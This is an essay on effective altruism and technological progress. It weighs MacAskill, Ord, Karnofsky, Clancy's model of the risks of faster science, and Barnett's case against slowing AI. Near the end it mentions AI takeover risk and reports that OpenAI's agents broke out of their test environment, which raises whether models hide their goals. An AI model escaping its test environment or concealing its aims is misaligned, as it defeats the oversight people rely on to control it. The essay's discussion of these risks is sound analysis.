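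In her review of *What We Owe The Future*, which shares the book's title, the journalist Kelsey Piper says that most longtermists are substantially more worried about losing control of AI than MacAskill is. She also finds his position on growth odd, because causing or preventing a thousand years of stagnation would by any normal standard be one of the most important things anyone ever did, yet on his view it may barely affect where humanity ends up. Piper would rather work on preventing extinction in the next century, since people can build better protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases and see whether it works. She describes MacAskill as eccentric "even within the movement he founded," which counts against citing his chapter as the movement's view of progress.

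### Could faster progress bring the end closer?

Toby Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the long-run value of speeding up everything depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity.

In a simple version of his argument, a year of human life is worth 1 unit today and will be worth 10 units by the time humanity ends. If everyone jumps one year ahead, they skip a year at today's level. If humanity still ends on the same date, they get an extra year at the final level, for a net gain of 9. But if the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year, and the net change is −1. In the version published by Forethought, a research group where MacAskill works, Ord gives an example in which faster progress leads someone to discover a weapon earlier, and the weapon, which is more accessible and more destructive than nuclear bombs, leads to extinction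 soon afterward.

Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without learning anything about how humanity will end. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. He suggests either finding out more about how humanity will end or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

MacAskill and Ord describe two kinds of danger. In a stagnant world, risk builds up with every year that people live beside weapons they can't defend against, so it makes sense to hurry through that period. In Ord's example, the risk comes from reaching a particular invention, and hurrying only makes it come sooner. Advanced AI could end that dangerous period or be the invention that kills humanity, so a general enthusiasm for progress doesn't settle what to do about AI.

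### Karnofsky's sum

Most people expect the economy to grow by a few percent a year indefinitely, because it has done so for as long as they can remember. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* calculates where 2% annual growth would lead. The economy would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

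Some readers replied that people can keep creating value without using more material, and Schliesser makes the same objection to MacAskill. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection works well for small numbers, since a better song doesn't need more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to believe for a whole civilization per atom. Karnofsky admits he can imagine this, but says it would take a far more radical change than anything in history so far.

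Another reaction was "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?", which Karnofsky addresses in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*. He tries to view history as a billions-of-years-old observer would, to whom today's growth has only just started. This is a useful way to see how strange the present is, but it doesn't show that anything will change soon. Another 200 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 52 times larger, and the number of atoms wouldn't prevent that.

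Karnofsky needs a different argument to get from "eventually" to "this century". Growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and a curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the historical data reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits. He also acknowledges an open debate about whether Roodman chose the right shape of curve, so his case has to depend mostly on the argument about AI.

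For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do research would restore it. Companies could copy an AI researcher much faster than anyone can raise and educate a human one, and the copies' discoveries would help pay for computers to run more of them. On MacAskill's fourfold rule, if research effort doubled every year, technology would double every two years instead of every 35. So Karnofsky's explosion and MacAskill's stagnation can come from the same model of growth. They disagreed mainly over whether AI would supply the researchers in time. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance this century, roughly twice the chance that follows from MacAskill's numbers.

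Karnofsky does not treat an explosion as certain. Growth might instead fade as people run out of new ideas and resources, or a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI itself might cause a permanent economic collapse. An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits of the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would get there within 20.

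He compares humanity to passengers who chat about their seatbelts while their plane accelerates down a runway that is running out. He wants more people to think about whether they can affect what happens next, but the essay doesn't call for faster growth.

In another essay from 2021, Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. Rowing means helping the ship go faster on its current course, as promoting science and economic growth does. Steering means working out where the ship should go and avoiding what lies in the way. Someone who expects the ship to drift slowly for centuries has good reason to row. If a strong current is about to carry it off, another rower adds very little, and someone needs to watch for rocks. This is why Karnofsky doesn't campaign for growth, even though he expects more of it than almost any economist does.

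### Stalling or accelerating?

MacAskill has moved much closer to Karnofsky's view since 2022. In 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities) soon afterward. In a paper that year he argued that people should prepare for a century's worth of technological change in a decade. His later essay series, *Better Futures*, is about improving the future in ways other than avoiding near-term catastrophes, and covers subjects such as AI rights and the governance of space. Neither preparing for rapid change nor improving the future in these ways requires AI to arrive sooner.

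Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he is helping to guide AI development from inside one of the companies advancing it. In 2024, shortly before he moved there, he argued for "if-then commitments", under which a company promises that if its models gain a certain dangerous ability, it will hold them back until it has specific safeguards. Such a commitment restrains a company only when that condition is met, and is much weaker than the pause Lifland wants.

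The latest evidence on AI looks more like acceleration than stagnation. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a rate at which it would take 33 years to double.

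These figures are compatible. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and an AI that finishes a ten-times-longer programming task doesn't make a hospital or a building site ten times more productive. Businesses also take years to reorganize around a new technology. Still, 2.1% is what Karnofsky calls "Business As Usual", so the explosion has not yet reached the economy. The figure doesn't support a prediction of imminent stagnation either. MacAskill's 35% now looks much too high, mainly because software that can do research no longer seems distant.

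### Wanting progress and slower AI

When the book came out, some critics attacked MacAskill for valuing growth too highly. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* complained that he and his peers treat technological stagnation as a terrifying prospect. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* makes its accusation in its title, though MacAskill thinks that growth must end. He wants "the engine of technological progress" to keep running, and even argues that the risk of stagnation is enough to make having more children good for the long-term future. These views are very hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists oppose technology. Lifland's views are weaker evidence against that claim, because he thinks that contributing to technological progress in general is roughly neutral and that speeding up AI is bad.

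On AI, MacAskill's book is much weaker evidence for either side. He wrote that he just didn't know whether accelerating AI development would be good or bad, whereas a decelerationist would have thought it bad. He counted the risk of stagnation as a reason in favor of accelerating it.

Someone who shares all of MacAskill's fears of stagnation can still want AI to advance more slowly. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a century, a ten-year government delay to advanced AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to it. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at 3%, so the delay would lower the overall risk if it reduced the takeover risk by more than a thirtieth. With Lifland's estimate of 35%, a reduction of about one part in 350 would be enough. This calculation leaves out the people who would die waiting for cures that AI might have found, which is the loss that Andreessen cares about. It also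 assumes that the delay ends, and a pause that became a permanent ban could produce the stagnation that MacAskill warned of.

Karnofsky forecasts an explosion in his essays, but that doesn't show whether he wants one or wants to prevent it. MacAskill's change of mind has weakened the best reason in his book for hurrying, because if human-level AI may be only a few years away, people don't need to speed it up to escape centuries of stagnation.

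## Can dangerous technology be slowed without slowing the rest?

The idea behind Ord's suggestion, advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, dates back to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. If this is possible, effective altruists can consistently want slower frontier AI and faster progress elsewhere. Otherwise, their critics have a point when they treat slowing AI as slowing progress in general.

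Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few illegal factories do limited damage. But a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. Bans are also hardest to enforce on technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. People can still affect how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defenses in place before many independent groups had the weapons.

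Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defense against it is fifteen years away, leaving people vulnerable for five years. Researchers could close the gap by finding the defense five years sooner, or governments could delay the weapon by five years. One laboratory with one donor can work on a defense without anyone else's agreement, but a delay needs the cooperation of nearly everyone who could build the weapon. While the delay lasts, people also lose any good uses of the same technology.

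### Lamps and DNA orders

Far-UVC light is a good example of advancing a defense. This ultraviolet light kills airborne germs and seems to be safe for people in the room. It should work on new viruses, and installing it doesn't require restricting biology. In their exchange in Asterisk magazine, Collier and Crawford both want it, for different reasons. Effective altruists see it as a defense against engineered pandemics, while Crawford hopes to "basically eliminate respiratory disease". Collier once guessed that progress advocates would want to fund a study of it because people lose so much working time to ordinary infections, and about two days later Crawford tweeted that argument.

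Screening DNA orders is closer to delaying a danger. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens before shipping it, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt helped create SecureDNA, a system for doing this. Screening obstructs one use of the technology and leaves almost every customer alone. But it shares a weakness with Bostrom's bans, since a terrorist only has to find one company that doesn't check, though the lamps would still help if one did.

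Bostrom's own choice of a technology to hurry is harder to defend. In the 2002 paper that named differential development, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should come early. He thought that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence would shorten the period between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defenses against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence is now the technology that many effective altruists most want to slow. Crawford cites this as a great example of how hard it is to predict the future. He is right, and the example should also worry anyone confident that AI ought to come later.

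### Crawford and Collier on steering

Crawford agrees that "there is not a single dial of progress" and that people should steer it. He complains that he hears far more praise for steering in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he says, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress", and in 2024 he thought this was already happening with AI. He would have companies test models before release and monitor them afterward, but he opposes any new agency that has to approve AI systems in advance, especially one that expects developers to prove them safe.

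Collier answers that steering technology is at least as much about what to build as what to slow. She says very little of Esvelt's work is regulatory, and the AI safety researchers around her design evaluations and look for ways to get useful work out of models that may be dangerous. Effective altruists worry mostly about AI and gene synthesis, so most technologies don't need steering.

Collier makes Bostrom's idea sound gentler than it was when she describes it as steering technology because people can't slow it down. His definition includes slowing dangerous technologies, and the same paper defends using force, as a last resort, against a country that refuses to regulate nanotechnology. People who warn about a real risk can't easily control how strongly the public responds. Collier concedes to Crawford that reasonable fears of nuclear weapons fed the antinuclear movement of the 1970s, which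 helped bring about what she calls a terrible overregulation of nuclear power.

Collier is more convincing than Crawford on biology, where her examples are concrete. Crawford's warning about AI has proved fairly accurate, since Lifland and others now want a pause as soon as possible. But the waiting period that Amodei proposes for new models shows that a call for delay can be as specific as anything in biosecurity.

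### Clancy's test: is faster science worth the danger?

A donor can choose to fund lamps and not viruses. Much of Open Philanthropy's work on innovation can't be targeted that precisely, because better peer review or more visas for scientists will speed up whatever scientists are doing. Even carefully targeted work can end up advancing a different technology. Matt Clancy, who now runs the Abundance and Growth Fund, told 80,000 Hours that video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once. Those chips and the text that people had put online were then used to build large language models.

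The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. He then asks whether speeding up all of science is good, given that it also brings new dangers sooner. His model covers engineered viruses but not the dangers of AI, because the leading AI companies work mostly outside the academic science that his grants affect.

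Open Philanthropy's staff were debating whether to keep subsidizing faster science, which people who oppose progress would be unlikely to do. If they had decided against it, the funder would not have tried to hinder science. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that it could have moved the money to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare, or been more selective about which science to support.

Clancy compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. In his model, a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and also lengthens lives. The benefits take about 74 years to arrive, because discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to reach the average person. But the year of science also makes a "time of perils" start a year sooner. From about 2038, small groups can engineer deadly viruses, and everyone faces an additional risk of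 death each year. That period lasts until something changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide, which Clancy gives a 2% chance each year.

He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. An additional year of danger threatens both, since a child who dies will never have children. The benefits of science come in time only for the grandchild, whose life is about 0.125% better because of higher income and 0.261% better because of better health. If the added risk of death is d per year, the parent should want the year of science when

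2d < 0.125% + 0.261%,

or when d is below about 0.19%. In Clancy's full model, with realistic assumptions about health, the break-even risk is 0.13%.

To estimate the real risk, he uses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, debated with specialists. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median biosecurity expert gave about 10%. There were only 14 of these experts. Clancy converted the answers into yearly risks and put them into the model:

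| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of $1 spent on science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science is a bad bet, in years of the present world's wellbeing | 19,000 | 95 |

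If there were no time of perils, science would be worth 69 times as much as the cash. With a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' figure implies about 170,000 additional deaths in an average year, and the experts' figure implies about 3 million. Either toll would be terrible, but neither comes close to outweighing the benefits of science.

Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy's results imply that a year of science is worth about 8 days of the present world's wellbeing on the experts' figures and about 11 days on the superforecasters'. If the experts are right, the additional year of danger also brings a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the whole future. The expected loss then exceeds the benefit if the future is worth more than 8 × 4,375 days of the present world's wellbeing, or about 95 years. With the superforecasters' odds, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

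Most people would probably agree that the future is worth more than 95 years like this one. A longtermist who hopes civilization will last for millions of years would also think it is worth more than 19,000 such years. So a longtermist who took the model literally would not want to speed up science on either forecast.

Clancy doesn't take it that literally, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He notes that the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also rated the risk from asteroids and other natural disasters more than ten times as high as the least worried did, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. These are decent reasons to discount the experts, though someone can predict colleagues' opinions well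 without knowing much about viruses.

Even if the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing down wouldn't help. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by finding defenses sooner. That leaves a chance of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

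But even a 6% chance matters when the stakes are this high. Multiplying the experts' 1 in 4,375 by 6% gives about 1 in 70,000, and 11 × 70,000 days is about 2,100 years, which is still far less than a longtermist thinks the future is worth. However, Clancy's numbers also give a 6% chance that the danger is large and faster science reduces it. In the earlier example, if all research went 25% faster, the weapon would arrive after eight years and the defense after twelve, so people would be vulnerable for four years instead of five. A longtermist therefore has to compare the harm in the first case with the gain in the second, and the model doesn't show which is larger.

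Clancy advises pursuing faster science and lower risk separately, much as a government might cut taxes to promote growth and also subsidize clean energy. He would put more weight on speed. His approach keeps the part of Bostrom's idea about advancing defenses but leaves out delaying dangerous technologies.

### Is a fifth of the money enough?

Open Philanthropy's own biosecurity team disagreed with Clancy's inputs. Berger and Oehlsen write that the team thinks the tournament's forecasts "badly underestimate the risks in coming decades", a view they call "unusually plausible" given the team's expertise and evidence that has come out since the tournament. The disagreement matters even without counting extinction, because in Clancy's model faster science does more harm than good if the risk is more than about 3.4 times the experts' estimate.

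The organization compromised by keeping its metascience program but setting aside about 20% of the money for work that should help biosecurity, even if that isn't the work's main purpose. Berger and Oehlsen write that they believe this is enough to make the whole program good for biosecurity, but they don't show a calculation.

They are right only if each dollar in the protective fifth of the funding reduces biological risk by more than four times as much as an average dollar in the rest increases it. This may well be true. Many metascience grants have little to do with biology, and a grant to study vaccine policy, for example, should reduce the risk much more than a grant to replicate economics papers increases it.

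In Clancy's model, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so bringing it forward by a year adds about 2% to people's exposure. A program that speeds up science by a year must therefore cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to avoid raising the overall risk. Clancy estimates that a normal year of science cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%, so the protective work would have to be nearly eight times as effective against engineered viruses as science usually is against other causes of death. Spending 20% of the budget on it might achieve that if the funder chose the projects mainly for biosecurity, but Berger and Oehlsen say the projects are not optimized for it. The 20% figure is a reasonable guess, but the claim that it is enough is so far unsupported.

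### Can AI's medicine be separated from its danger?

AI is a harder case than biology because the same general-purpose model can help design both drugs and viruses. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that making AI obedient won't solve this, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous if it worked for a doomsday cult. He thinks superintelligence would probably speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. Some recipes can be ruinous only if they are discovered before a defense against them, which is a reason to build defenses early. But if some recipes have no practical defense, people can only avoid the research that leads to them.

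Matthew Barnett, who cofounded an AI startup and still considers himself an effective altruist, also thinks that AI's usefulness and its danger come together. He concludes that companies should go faster. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (January 2026), he argues that AI could bring billions of living people better medicine and much more wealth, and that nobody can predict what a delay would do over billions of years.

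Barnett mainly targets a later essay by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than faster progress, because the future could hold more than 10^23 human lives. Barnett replies that this argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build a civilization of their own. He grants that human extinction would be an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but he weighs it against the lives that AI could save.

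Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. About 60 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million expected deaths among people now living. If AI could prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by roughly 0.75 points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths at first, which seems more realistic, roughly 0.075 points would be enough. So someone who cares only about people alive today could still favor a short delay.

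Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve even that. He thinks that the risk of extinction is very low, and that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, and Bostrom had listed the futility of trial and error among the features of existential risk. A commenter called titotal also made the good point that people find it harder to adapt when technology changes very fast. If safety comes from experience, companies need time to gain that experience before they release the next model.

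Barnett also saw no evidence that the good behavior of current models was an elaborate deception. About six months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. The incident makes models' good behavior in ordinary conversations less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that they are hiding their goals.

In reply to Barnett's essay, Guy Raveh suggested that companies could speed up scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett answered in March 2026 that general-purpose agents able to do many human jobs would help medicine far more than specialized scientific tools. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI machines, because those also needed new industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He concluded that with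 general-purpose agents, "you can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful."

Barnett is probably right that narrow tools can't replace general ones. But his MRI example weakens the case against a short delay. If new treatments have to wait for trials, factories and hospitals, getting a better model six months late should delay them by at most six months, and possibly much less. Slowing frontier development also leaves existing models in use. A hospital can keep finding new uses for this year's model while companies test the next one, so people miss only the next model's improvements for a few months.

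Frontier AI is also easier to slow than Bostrom's nanobots would be, because training the best models takes huge data centers full of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. But AI has enormous commercial potential, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. A temporary slowdown among a few large companies is therefore plausible, but a permanent ban is much less so.

Bostrom has since put more weight on the harm of waiting. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a later paper in which he treats continuing disease and death as a slow catastrophe, so indefinite delay does massive and certain harm. Beff Jezos, the best-known promoter of effective accelerationism, praised him for endorsing acceleration. But Mindplex's headline sums up Bostrom's advice as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth", meaning that AI development should move quickly at first and slow down at the most delicate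 stage.

### What effective altruists think of a pause

Barnett has complained that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value that unites much of the movement more strongly than its other values do. He says a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for cofounding his company. One person replied that many effective altruists regard campaigners for a pause as a fringe. The insult shows that some people treat the question as a test of loyalty, but not how many do.

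The survey evidence is thin. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* asked readers of LessWrong, a forum for rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism. The most popular option was to pause AI now if the whole world did so, and voters strongly supported slow progress and a pause after a disaster. Almost nobody wanted one country or company to pause alone, and most voters strongly opposed never building human-level AI. If slowing AI were sacred to these voters, they would probably care less whether everyone else joined in. But only about 30 people voted, and they chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction.

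Some voters clearly dissented in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a parallel poll on the EA Forum in August 2025. One, Arepo, weakly favored moderate regulation but thought the movement greatly overstated the case for extinction risk and understated AI's benefits. Another voter worried that even the policies they supported would constrain AI too much.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes a much larger survey, in which roughly 1,850 people said in 2024 which causes matter most and how the movement should divide its resources. Their answers don't show whether they want to slow AI, because someone who ranks AI risk first might want a global pause or more money for researchers who make models safer without delaying them.
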